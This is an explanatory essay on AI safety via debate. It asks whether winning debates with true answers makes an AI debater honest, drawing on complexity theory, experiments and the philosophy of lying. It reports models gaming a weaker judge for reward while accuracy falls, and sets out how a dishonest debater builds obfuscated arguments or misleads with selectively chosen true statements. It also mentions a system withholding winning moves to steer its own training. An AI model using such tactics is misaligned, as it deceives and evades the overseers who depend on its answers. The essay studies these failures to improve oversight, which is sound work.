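# Whether winning debates with true answers makes an AI debater honest

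## The debate game and the claim that true answers win

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot reliably check. Two AI systems answer the same question and argue about it in front of a judge, who may be a person or a less capable AI model. The judge picks a winner, and training reinforces whatever wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that debaters trained to win would give true answers, even to questions well beyond the judge's ability.

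### Why a weaker judge needs help

To train a system on human goals, someone or something has to score its work. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard the scoring is. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. For the hardest tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the scorer to notice, so a high score shows only that the answer looked right.

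Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, shows how this can go wrong even with school arithmetic. Wang trained small language models to solve word problems, with another language model's approval as the only reward. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The trained model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge approved the answer. In one pairing of model and judge, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% over training, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

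Most of Wang's judges were at least as large as the models they scored, so the problem doesn't require a weak judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did use a weaker judge to score a Gemini model's solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. When the model had no opponent, its reward kept climbing as its accuracy declined. This is judge exploitation, which means winning by using the judge's systematic errors.

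A judge working alone has to search the whole answer for a mistake. If an opponent writes "the last sum should be 41", the judge only has to add three numbers to check that claim.

### The rules

The game of 2018 has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an opening answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
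4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs instructions for step 4, and the proposal suggests something like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In everyday use, the system can stop after step 2, without a debate.

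Unlike a school debating contest, the game lets each debater choose the answer it defends. Many experiments assign sides instead. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, had one debater give an answer and made the other a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected that answer. They polled the judge eight times per debate and split the reward in proportion to the votes, so if six votes favoured the answer, the debater who gave it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

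The debaters are given opposed rewards because two debaters with a shared reward could agree on a consistent lie. Nobody has a formula for honesty that could be used to reward both debaters whenever both are honest.

The debaters learn by self-play, in which one model plays both sides and training adjusts it according to the results. Because the model is its own opponent, getting better at answering makes attacking harder, and vice versa. The precedent is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go by playing itself. A novice who cannot tell whether one of its moves is good can still count the score once two strong players have finished the game.

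### The central claim

The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In the original example, Alice (the usual name for the first debater) recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge now favours Alice. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Only the judge's final verdict counts, and the debate should continue until neither side can say anything more that would change it.

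If lies are easier to refute than to tell, debaters who play optimally give true answers. Play is optimal when neither debater could do better by changing strategy, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Alice's strategy gives a false answer to some question. Bob then has a reply that beats it, so Alice would do better by switching to the true answer, which means the original pair of strategies was not an equilibrium.

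Irving and colleagues therefore hope that at every equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, each looking for details the other missed. They also hope that self-play can get close to an equilibrium and stay there, and that the resulting debaters would be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures. They call the central claim empirical and say it may hold for some kinds of questions and judges but fail for others.

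The first evidence was a toy game with pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters see the picture, and the judge, a small image classifier, sees only the pixels they reveal. One debater defends the right digit and the other a wrong one. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, it sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time. The honest side's win rate was only 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a particular wrong digit at the start. The result is encouraging, but the conditions were very favorable, since no debater could lie about a pixel and a search program with full access to the judge chose the moves.

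### Counting primes

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are up to 100. The correct answer is 25, but Alice says 26. The judge cannot count primes but can add and can test whether a single small number is prime. The rules require Alice to split her count between the two halves of the range. Bob then picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and Alice must split that count the same way.

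| Range in dispute | Alice's split | True counts | Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1–50: 15, 51–100: 11 | 15 and 10 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 51–75: 6, 76–100: 5 | 6 and 4 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 76–88: 2, 89–100: 3 | 2 and 2 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 89–94: 2, 95–100: 1 | 1 and 1 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 89–91: 2, 92–94: 0 | 1 and 0 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 89–90: 1, 91: 1 | 1 and 0 | 91 |

Alice must now call 91 prime. The judge checks that 91 = 7 × 13, and Bob wins.

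Alice could have hidden the extra prime somewhere else, but she could not have got rid of it. If a total is false and the two parts add up to it, at least one part is false, and Bob challenges that part next. Had she said 24, she would have ended up denying that some real prime is prime. If she says 25 and splits truthfully every time, Bob has no false claim to challenge. But she loses if she gives the right total and splits it falsely, for example into 16 and 9. To win, she has to defend the correct answer by correct steps. In debate theory, this is called the honest strategy, a term that implies nothing about belief.

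The judge did six additions and one primality check, and doubling the range adds only one more split. For all numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, the judge would need about 1,000 additions and one check, while counting the primes directly would be infeasible. The debaters have the harder task, because Bob has to know which half's count is false, and in this game that means knowing the true counts.

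A debate in words can narrow in the same way. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine one debater submitting a large change to a program and the other reviewing it. The reviewer says a function returns a wrong value. The first debater traces through the function, the reviewer disputes one call to a library, and the first debater cites the documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

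### The complexity result

Irving and colleagues generalise the pattern by replacing the human with a computer procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can settle only fairly easy questions. If one system may propose a solution x for H to check, the pair can settle questions of the form "is there an x that H accepts?" If an opponent may then reply with y, they can settle questions of the form "is there an x that H accepts whatever y the opponent picks?", written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question. Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀ to the formula.

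The theorem concerns debates whose number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question. For any problem in the class PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play gives the correct answer. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. With a suitable judge, optimal play therefore gives correct answers to far harder questions than the judge could settle alone.

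The judge can also decide the debate after reading very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out the result of every elementary step of a computation, and Bob then points to one step he claims is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three of Alice's bits, which comes to about 23 bits for a computation of a million steps.

### What the theorem assumes

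The theorem's designer chooses a judge, H, to suit the problem. H never errs on the final check, is never swayed by fluent writing, and always rejects an argument if one step is refuted. Human judges can't be designed this way, and the evidence on them is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left more than four in ten people wrong. The team also tested five commercial AI models as judges without giving them a prior belief, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from about 85% to 90%. One small open model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

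Carro and colleagues also report a finding that they say could challenge the central claim. When copies of one AI judge conferred in threes after a debate, a judge that disagreed with the other two gave in more often when it was right (25.8%) than when it was wrong (17.7%). This looks like weak evidence against the claim, because the judges were conferring, not playing the debate game, and the pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models.

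*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) raises a more direct worry. In the study, 369 people judged debates about detective stories in which one side used devices such as jargon, padding or fallacies. The devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The team kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one AI judge, so the devices were selected for their effect, as they would be in training to win. The study leaves open whether the effects would cancel out if both debaters used such devices.

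Even a judge who reasons perfectly can reward a false answer if the debaters can't reveal enough facts. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) call a debate truth-promoting if every equilibrium leads to the true answer. They study games in which debaters reveal facts one at a time to a judge who reasons perfectly about probabilities. Their analysis can be used to construct a simple example of failure. Suppose there are ten switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and the question is the probability that an even number are on. The debaters see all ten but may reveal only eight. Whatever they reveal, the judge's estimate stays at one half. The scoring rewards the debater whose answer is closer to that estimate, so the optimal opening answer is "one half", although both debaters know that the truth is 0 or 1.

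The theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano show what can happen without it, using the example of RSA-2048, a very large number known to be composite. Suppose Alice argues that it has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that one half of the argument is false, but he can't reliably say which half unless he can factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this toy case would defeat debate in practice. But in tests with human debaters on physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often build "obfuscated arguments", whose flaw neither side could locate. They now describe their original hope as "overly optimistic".

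Later theory removes part of the assumption. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed games in which the honest strategy takes little more computation than solving the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. A companion post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains that lying then takes more computation than refuting a lie, provided someone can write out the whole computation in steps that people could check. That written version may be impossibly long. The prover-estimator protocol of 2025 is meant to avoid the need for it by having Bob assign probabilities to Alice's subclaims, while Alice must say where those probabilities are wrong. If neither can locate a flaw, Bob wins. As a result, some correct arguments also lose, namely those that depend on very small changes in the probabilities.

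Finally, the theorem describes optimal play, which no trained system achieves. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer practice it, and then lose to a debater that goes back to lying. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, say a developer would have to show that training has come close to equilibrium. They add that a system might avoid trying certain winning moves so that training does not reinforce them.

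Suppose, though, that the judge is sound, the debaters are strong enough and training has reached optimal play. Asked how many primes there are up to 100, Alice answers 25. The theorem shows that this answer wins, but not why the system playing Alice gives it. In the theorem, Alice is only a strategy, a rule that assigns a move to every position in the game. The proof holds whether the system says 25 because it believes that is the count or because any other number would lose the debate.

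## What "honest" means when said of a debater

Writers on debate would all call Alice honest when she answers 25, but they mean different things by it. Depending on the paper, an honest debater is the player on the correct side, a player who follows a prescribed strategy, a system that outputs correct answers, or a system that asserts only what it believes. Readers can easily mistake a result about one of these for a result about another, and writers sometimes switch between them within a sentence.

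### The player on the correct side

In their 2018 image experiment, Irving and colleagues used "honest" as the name of a role. The honest player defended the right digit, and the other player was called the liar. The judge's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2% when the debaters picked four pixels, and it reached 88.9% when they picked six.

The judge had ten digits to choose from when working alone and only two in a debate. Irving and colleagues compensated for this in the comparison with random pixels by playing every picture nine times, once for each wrong digit, and giving the liar the win if any of the nine lies succeeded. With six pixels, the honest player won 87.4% of the time when it moved first and 90.4% when it moved second. It did worst in four-pixel games where it moved first and the liar could change its story during the game, winning only 51.0% of the time.

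Irving and colleagues believe that the best equilibrium has two honest debaters, and they fixed the roles only to test this. They argue that if the honest player beats every liar, honesty is the optimal strategy, and "an agent trained to optimal play would become honest." This argument uses "honest" first for a role and then for a trained system. The experiment provides little evidence about trained systems, since it had no trained debaters. A search program picked the moves, trying 10,000 continuations for each, whether it was defending the right digit or the wrong one. The 88.9% measures how strongly this judge and these rules favour the correct side.

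The distinction is easy to see with human debaters. Irving and colleagues also built a website on which two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each may reveal one pixel. The team advises assigning sides at random, because otherwise both people might prefer to tell the truth, and the game would test nothing. A person who is assigned the false answer and argues it well has not become dishonest. Similarly, a language model that wins from the correct side has not shown that it is honest if the experimenter assigned it that side.

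### The player who follows the protocol

In the theory of debate, "honest" describes a strategy. A protocol in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues is a set of instructions for two debaters and a judge. Alice argues that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. The instructions must meet two conditions.

- **Completeness:** if the correct answer is yes and Alice follows her instructions, the judge says yes with a probability of at least *c*, whatever Bob does.
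- **Soundness:** if the correct answer is no and Bob follows his instructions, the judge says yes with a probability of at most *s*, whatever Alice does.

Here *c* is greater than one half and *s* is smaller. The honest player is the one whom the facts favour, playing as instructed.

Neither condition mentions belief, and at some steps the instructions may require Alice to set her own view aside. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the correct answer as the outcome of a procedure that consults human judgement. Suppose the debate is about a contract, and one step is to decide whether a clause is clear. The judge can ask a person, but Alice has to predict what the person would say. If she thinks people tend to misread such clauses, honest play still requires her to give the answer she expects from the person instead of her own.

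In the later prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob has to say how probable each of Alice's subclaims is, which sounds more like ordinary honesty. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can play honestly by giving each a 10% chance of being false. For a person, that would be a sincere expression of uncertainty. In the proof, however, Bob gets his probabilities by playing Alice against herself many times. He adjusts them until she can no longer tell them from the truth, so they only need to be good enough for this particular opponent.

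Honest play differs even more from everyday honesty in a newer protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice defends a statistical assumption on the ground that most published papers on the subject support it. She lists two thirds of the papers as supporting it. If no more than half actually do, then at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of her list, are listed wrongly. Under the protocol, Bob should pick a paper from the list at random and continue the debate about that one. He has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a false entry, and repeating the debate can bring that chance close to certainty.

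Li and colleagues prove that "honestly and correctly" following this protocol is a dominant strategy, meaning the best strategy whatever the opponent does. With the new protocol, they write, "on each individual question, honesty is the best policy." The prover-estimator protocol has a weaker guarantee. Bob has a winning reply to each strategy that Alice might settle on, but his reply may depend on her strategy in complicated ways.

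The proverb describes the mathematics better than it describes Bob, who need not have any opinion about the paper he picks. Up to three-quarters of the time, there may be nothing wrong with that paper. Alice can lose even when she is sincere and correct. Suppose she reports that exactly 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, which is true. Bob can point out that a single bad paper would overturn the majority, and then she loses. To play honestly in the protocol's sense, she must find a supporting argument that can survive a few errors.

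### The system that gives correct answers

Buhl and colleagues ask what a developer could show about a finished system. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by producing false results. They want to argue that debate training makes the agent honest, and they "define honesty as outputting correct answers." So they argue that the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.

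This sense of "honest" is narrower than the aim of the research programme behind it. The *Debate Sequence*, a series of posts by the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, gives the goal as using scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check) "to train honest AI systems." Someone who reads only that sentence will probably expect a claim about the systems' character, but the safety argument is about how often their answers are right.

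Defining honesty by an error rate is practical because nobody has to find out what the agent believes. But suppose one agent gets 3 answers in 100 wrong by mistake and another gives 3 false answers in 100 on purpose. This definition counts them as equally honest, although most people would trust only the first with the next project. Buhl and colleagues address the risk that an agent will save its errors for where they would do the most harm, but in another part of their argument.

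They also don't use the definition consistently. At one point they suggest that a technical condition might become unnecessary "if we aim only for honesty rather than accuracy." That contrast makes no sense if honesty means correct output. Presumably "honesty" there is closer to the everyday sense, in which a system that admits it doesn't know is honest without being accurate.

### The system that says what it believes

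Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, give the two properties different names. They define three terms, where *S* is any statement.

- A system is **truthful** if, whenever it states *S*, *S* is true.
- A system is **honest** if, whenever it states *S*, it believes *S*.
- A system is **undeluded** if, whenever it believes *S*, *S* is true.

They define honesty more strictly than truthfulness. A truthful system rarely states falsehoods, since nobody can make many statements without ever being wrong. An honest system never asserts what it doesn't believe. To decide what a system believes, they favour attributing to it the beliefs that predict its competent behaviour and match the computations that produce that behaviour.

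A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. But a truthful system need not be honest, because the definitions allow it to state a truth that it doesn't believe. Evans and colleagues think that a fully truthful system is "almost guaranteed to be honest". This is plausible if the only practical way to be right about everything is to form true beliefs and report them, but it is a guess about how such systems would work.

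The question about primes up to 100 supplies an example of every combination. The correct answer is 25.

| | Alice believes what she says | Alice does not believe what she says |
|---|---|---|
| **The statement is true** | She counts 25 primes and answers 25. | She counts 26, predicts that 25 will win the debate, and answers 25. |
| **The statement is false** | She mistakes 91 for a prime, counts 26 and answers 26. | She counts 25 and answers 26, hoping that Bob won't find the extra prime. |

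If the judge is sound and Bob plays well, Alice can win with either answer in the top row and loses with either answer in the bottom row. She gets the same penalty for the miscount as for the deliberate falsehood, and the same reward for answering 25 whether or not she believes it.

Evans and colleagues would rather hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness than one of honesty, and their reasons also apply to debaters. One is that outsiders can check whether a statement is true more easily than whether a system believes it. A developer might even build a system whose beliefs nobody could identify, so that it could lie undetected. They propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. Alice's sincere answer of 26 would violate that standard, because she could have tested whether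 7 divides 91.

Their second reason concerns systems with many parts. If a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something that colleagues know to be false, the company has arguably lied, although the spokesperson has not. A debater could have the same structure, with one model choosing the line of argument and another, which knows less, writing the speeches.

The third is "strategic delusion". Suppose training rewards a false statement and also penalises the system for saying anything it doesn't believe. The system can earn the reward and avoid the penalty by coming to believe the falsehood. So if a judge reliably prefers some wrong answer, adding a perfect lie detector to the debate would not necessarily bring out the right one. It might instead produce debaters who sincerely believe the wrong answer, and who would therefore be honest by the definition.

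When moral philosophers call honesty a virtue, they mean a settled trait of character, not just a record of sincere statements. We learn little about a shopkeeper's honesty from days when cheating would have lost customers, because the trait includes what the shopkeeper would do if cheating were profitable. Similarly, an honest system has a standing disposition to assert only what it believes and not to mislead. That disposition would carry over to other situations, whereas a debater can drop its role when the game ends.

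### Whether a lie has to be false

In the table's top right cell, Alice says something true that she believes to be false. She is lying by the traditional definition, which says that a lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. Augustine held that a person "may say a true thing and yet lie", and most philosophers have agreed.

Turri and Turri, in *The Truth about Lying*, tested this definition against ordinary usage. In their story, federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. He thinks she is at her brother's house, so he tells them she is at the grocery store, where she happens to be. Asked plainly whether Jacob had lied or told the truth, 78.3% of participants said he had lied. Only 8% said so in a version where he sincerely told the agents she was at her brother's house and was wrong.

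Those numbers support the traditional view, but Turri and Turri suspected that people were answering from Jacob's perspective or voicing disapproval. Their second experiment let participants separate the attempt from the result. This time, 88% said that Jacob "tried to tell a lie but failed to tell a lie", and only 2 of 41 said that he had succeeded. Turri and Turri concluded that a lie must be false.

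Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann argued in *Lying despite telling the truth* that the new answer options had caused this result. If saying something you disbelieve is enough to lie, it is hard to see how Jacob could try to lie and fail. Participants who understood lying this way had to read "failed to tell a lie" differently, most obviously as "failed to say something false". Wiegmann and colleagues therefore added to each option that Jacob's statement had turned out to be true. With that wording, 72% chose the option that he had told a lie.

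The reworded options seem fairer, since they let people acknowledge the accident without denying the lie. In a later paper, Turri and Turri suggest that lying may be a prototype concept, with falsity as a central feature of the typical lie. This claim is weaker than their original one and leaves room for atypical lies that are true. In *Does lying necessarily involve stating falsehoods?*, Szutta (2024) defends the traditional view on moral grounds, arguing that lying is rooted in an act of will, which does not depend on how the world is.

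The dispute affects how to read the central claim of debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. When Irving and colleagues apply this claim to counting primes, "lying" has to mean giving a false count. Suppose Alice believes that 91 is prime but gives the true counts throughout because she expects them to win. She will disbelieve one of her counts at every split, down to the claim that 91 is not prime. But Bob can't refute any of them, and the judge's final check will confirm what she said. A debate in which only true answers win would therefore contain no winning lies by Turri and Turri's definition, but might contain many by the traditional one.

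Alice is not honest in this case on either account. A debater can also be dishonest in a way that neither definition of lying covers, by asserting a statement only because it is likely to win, with no opinion about whether it is true. This is not a lie under the traditional definition, which requires the speaker to think the statement false. It still fails the test of Evans and colleagues, because the debater doesn't believe what it states.

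Evans and colleagues offer a third definition of a lie, designed for systems whose beliefs are hard to establish. They call an AI's statement a "lie" if it is false and some process has strongly selected it for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. They suggest distinguishing such lies from accidental falsehoods by checking what the system says in similar situations where the facts or its interests are different. If its statements change with its interests but hardly at all with the facts, its falsehoods count as lies.

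By that test, the sum of 31 that Wang's judge approved may have been only an arithmetic mistake. It would count as a lie if the model's errors had come to depend on what the judge would accept. Exploiting the judge can therefore produce lies in this sense even if the debater has no beliefs.

### Misleading with true statements

In the holiday debate, Alice warns that "your passport won't arrive in time." This is true of ordinary applications, but it leaves out the expedited service. If Alice has never heard of the service, she has made an innocent mistake. If she knows about it, she has misled the judge without saying anything she believes is false.

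Philosophers usually count this as deception but not as lying, since Alice only implies the false conclusion. Ordinary usage may be less strict. In *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*, Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer gave 400 people short stories in which a speaker implied something, and found evidence that the traditional definition is too narrow to capture what people mean by a lie. A system that always says what it believes can still mislead people this way, so the definition of an honest system needs the second clause, about not misleading.

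Evans and colleagues distinguish narrow truthfulness, which only requires avoiding falsehoods, from broad truthfulness. A broadly truthful system also avoids misleading people with true statements, is clear and informative, and admits the limits of its knowledge. They would like systems to be broadly truthful but think the idea is too vague to enforce.

They do suggest getting from the narrow kind to some of the broad kind by asking a truthful system follow-up questions, such as "Would a trusted third-party judge your statement to be misleading?" A traveller could ask Alice whether there is any quicker way to get a passport. In a debate the traveller doesn't have to think of the question, because Bob has a reason to bring the matter up.

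The liar in the image experiment had to work almost entirely in this way, since it could choose which pixels to show but not invent them. Most of its successes came from passing off another digit as an 8 or a 9, for example a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

Irving and colleagues suspect that their rules were to blame, because the players could reveal only white pixels. To prove that a digit was not an 8, the honest player would have needed to show a black pixel where an 8 has a white one. The liar did best when the rules kept its opponent from showing such evidence.

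Kovařík and Carey describe a similar problem in their model, where debaters can reveal only true facts. One fact may be an unlikely problem that would make the correct answer wrong, and another may be an equally unlikely circumstance that fixes it. The passport and the expedited service are such a pair. If the dishonest side reveals the problem, the judge's confidence in the correct answer collapses, and the honest side has to use a turn to reveal the fix. With enough such pairs, the dishonest side can keep doing this until the debate ends. The tactic works better because the judge in the model treats every fact as if it had come up by chance, without considering that a debater picked it.

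Irving and colleagues already proposed a remedy in 2018, which was to tell judges to punish misleading conduct once the other debater has exposed it, even if the debate then fails to settle the original question. Alice would lose for her remark about the passport, whether or not Alaska is the better holiday. This gives Bob a reason to look for omissions and Alice a reason to mention the expedited service herself.

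This remedy depends a good deal on the judge, however. Irving and colleagues point out that if a debater makes one moving argument and one weaker one, the judge may still be inclined to believe the moving argument even after the opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading. The remedy also does nothing about omissions that the opponent fails to notice.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can often choose among several sets of true statements that would all win, and can make that choice for its own purposes. A guarantee that verdicts are correct does not limit what else the judge comes to believe during the debate.

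Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a gap of this kind in their own plan. When their research agent finishes a paper, a debate would address questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. They say this debate might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading, or a poor choice of framing. They think that also holding debates about the agent's individual actions while it prepares the paper would reduce the risk somewhat, but that catching errors that seem harmless individually but cause harm together may require other methods.

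## The inference from winning to honesty, premise by premise

To get from "true answers win" to "the trained debater is honest" takes four premises and an intermediate conclusion.

- **P1.** Under optimal play, the true answer wins.
- **P2.** Training comes close to optimal play.
- **C1.** So the trained debater's answers are mostly true.
- **P3.** A system whose answers are reliably true is saying what it believes.
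- **P4.** It does so from a standing disposition.
- **C2.** So the trained debater is honest.

Irving and colleagues state the whole inference in one clause when they write that an agent trained to optimal play "would become honest." If P1 is true, an agent that has learned optimal play defends correct answers by correct steps (C1), which is enough if "honest" describes a strategy. If "honest" means asserting only what one believes, the inference also needs P3 and P4. The 2018 paper supports these only with the hope that, near optimal play, both agents might be trying to be honest, missing some arguments but not misleading anyone on purpose. Irving and colleagues call this hope "far from a solid argument."

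### What the payoff depends on

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate game precisely enough to show what goes into the reward. A verifier, V, turns each debate into a number between −1 and 1. If q is the question, a is Alice's answer and s is the list of messages, then

Alice's payoff = V(q, a, s) and Bob's payoff = −V(q, a, s).

A debater's payoff doesn't take its beliefs as an input, so two systems that would give the same answers and send the same messages in every debate earn the same payoffs, however they arrive at them. One Alice might reach 25 by counting the primes and another by imagining how Bob would attack each possible total, and no theorem about payoffs can give grounds for favouring one over the other.

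The payoff doesn't even determine which moves an optimal player makes. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, but many strategies may achieve it. When Alice says 25 and splits her count truthfully, Bob loses whether he challenges the range 1–50 or the range 51–100. Both challenges are therefore optimal, even though both are false accusations. Rohin Shah makes a similar point in the discussion under Abram Demski's post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. If the debaters speak in turn and the first has already taken the true answer, there is an equilibrium in which the second does whatever might give it a chance of winning. Shah expects both to be honest if they answer at the same time. But if they take turns, a single model trained by self-play to play both parts could give true answers as Alice and make false accusations as Bob.

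Designers could try to make the reward depend on what a debater believes. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. They think this would "make intentional lies trivial to discover if not to refute." But the discovery changes the reward only if the judge acts on it. If Alice gives a true answer that she doesn't believe, Bob may expose her and still lose. Demski imagines a tool that detects lying inside the network, combined with a penalty for any lying it finds. Demski points out that this penalty might stall ordinary debate training, because once one debater has given the best answer, the other has to lie to oppose it.

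### Whether true answers win

P1 is a theorem for debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. Real debaters have limited computing power, so "optimal" has to mean the best that systems of their size can do. Barnes and Christiano show that a liar with limited computing power can do rather well by using a method for constructing obfuscated arguments.

Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks another statement, A, which is about as likely to be true as false and which neither debater can settle. She then asserts both A and "if A, then F." Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the conditional is false because F is false, and if A is false, the conditional is true. Bob knows that F is false, so he knows that one of the two is wrong, but he can't tell which. Alice can defend each of them by a similar trick with a new statement, which leaves her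 with four claims, only one of them false. After ten rounds, her case rests on 1,024 claims, only one of them false, so a judge who checks one will almost certainly find it true.

Bob can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest Bob would say the same about a long, honest argument, so the judge can't simply believe him. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate gives the judge reason to trust an argument only if random checking would probably expose any fatal flaw. This holds if the argument is short, or if it would take many flaws to make it fail.

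In the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice challenges the probabilities Bob gives her subclaims. The protocol is meant for arguments that can survive a few flaws. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, and she gets it only if she correctly says whether his probability was too high or too low. If one of ten subclaims is false and Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false, she will probably challenge a true one, so his estimate is off by only a tenth. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to a hundredth, so she gains almost nothing by obfuscating.

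Their main result is close to a precise version of C1. Alice commits to a strategy, and Bob then replies as well as he can. In every approximate equilibrium of this game, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is small if the theorem's assumptions hold for nearly all questions. One assumption is stability, which means small changes in the subclaims' probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. The original preprint defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it.

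The other assumption is that some strategy available to Alice answers every subclaim correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a system with such a strategy "in some sense 'knows' the correct answer," so knowing an answer in this theorem means being able to output it when asked.

Demski and Shah also discuss the danger that Alice might always find a convincing reply, even when Bob points out a flaw. To encourage a beaten debater to concede, Demski proposed a non-zero-sum game in which a debater gains one point for an apparently decisive reply and loses two when the opponent makes one. Honest play is an equilibrium of this game, but there may be many others. If every argument has some reply that the judge finds convincing at first, true arguments are as vulnerable as false ones.

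Shah replied that the zero-sum game has a single, honest equilibrium if the liar runs out of convincing replies before the debate ends, because the honest side then gets the last word. If convincing replies never run out, no scoring rule based on the judge's opinion can guarantee that honesty is the only equilibrium, since the players cannot tell from the game which arguments are honest. Demski came to agree with much of this but preferred a weaker assumption, that a convincing false reply may always exist but is harder for training to find than a true one. On that view, the case for true answers depends on how training works as well as on the equilibria.

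### Whether training comes close to optimal play

A proof that a winning strategy exists need not provide a way to find it. The prover-estimator proof shows that a good enough Bob exists and needs only moderately more computation than Alice. But each adjustment to Bob's probabilities in the proof requires the true answers, which nobody has, so the procedure "cannot be run," as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note. Training has to find a good enough Bob another way.

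Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge to optimal play. Practising against a pool of earlier versions only sometimes prevents debaters from cycling between honesty and lying. They also noticed that when only winning counts, a debater who is behind has a reason to gamble, for example by lying. A graded score would discourage this but require more information from the judge.

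Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who do not know in advance how the judge decides and have to learn it from the verdicts. In one example, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question repeatedly. The proposer gives an answer and one of two arguments, and the responder replies "yes" or "no." One argument is conclusive, so the judge gives the true answer whatever the reply. If the proposer uses the other argument, the judge adopts the responder's reply. Neither debater knows which argument is conclusive.

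Suppose the proposer starts with a random combination of answer and argument, keeps it while it wins, and switches when it loses. This strategy loses at most 1.5 rounds on average, which is the best the proposer can do against the worst possible opponent. The responder's worst case is a proposer that always uses the conclusive argument for the true answer. The responder then loses every round whatever it says, so all its strategies are equally good in the worst case, including always repeating the proposer's answer. If the proposer that starts at random meets a responder that always repeats its answer, there is a one-in-four chance that the proposer starts with the false answer and the inconclusive argument and wins every round with them.

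Hardly anyone would train a responder to agree with its opponent, and a responder rewarded for winning would soon learn that disagreeing works better. Lechner and colleagues fix the problem by counting only the losses the responder could have avoided, which reduces the expected number of wrong answers to at most 1.5. The example still shows that a debater can keep winning with a false answer even when both sides play optimally by a standard definition. A second example is harder to fix, because in the worst case opponents who minimise their avoidable losses get half the answers wrong, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

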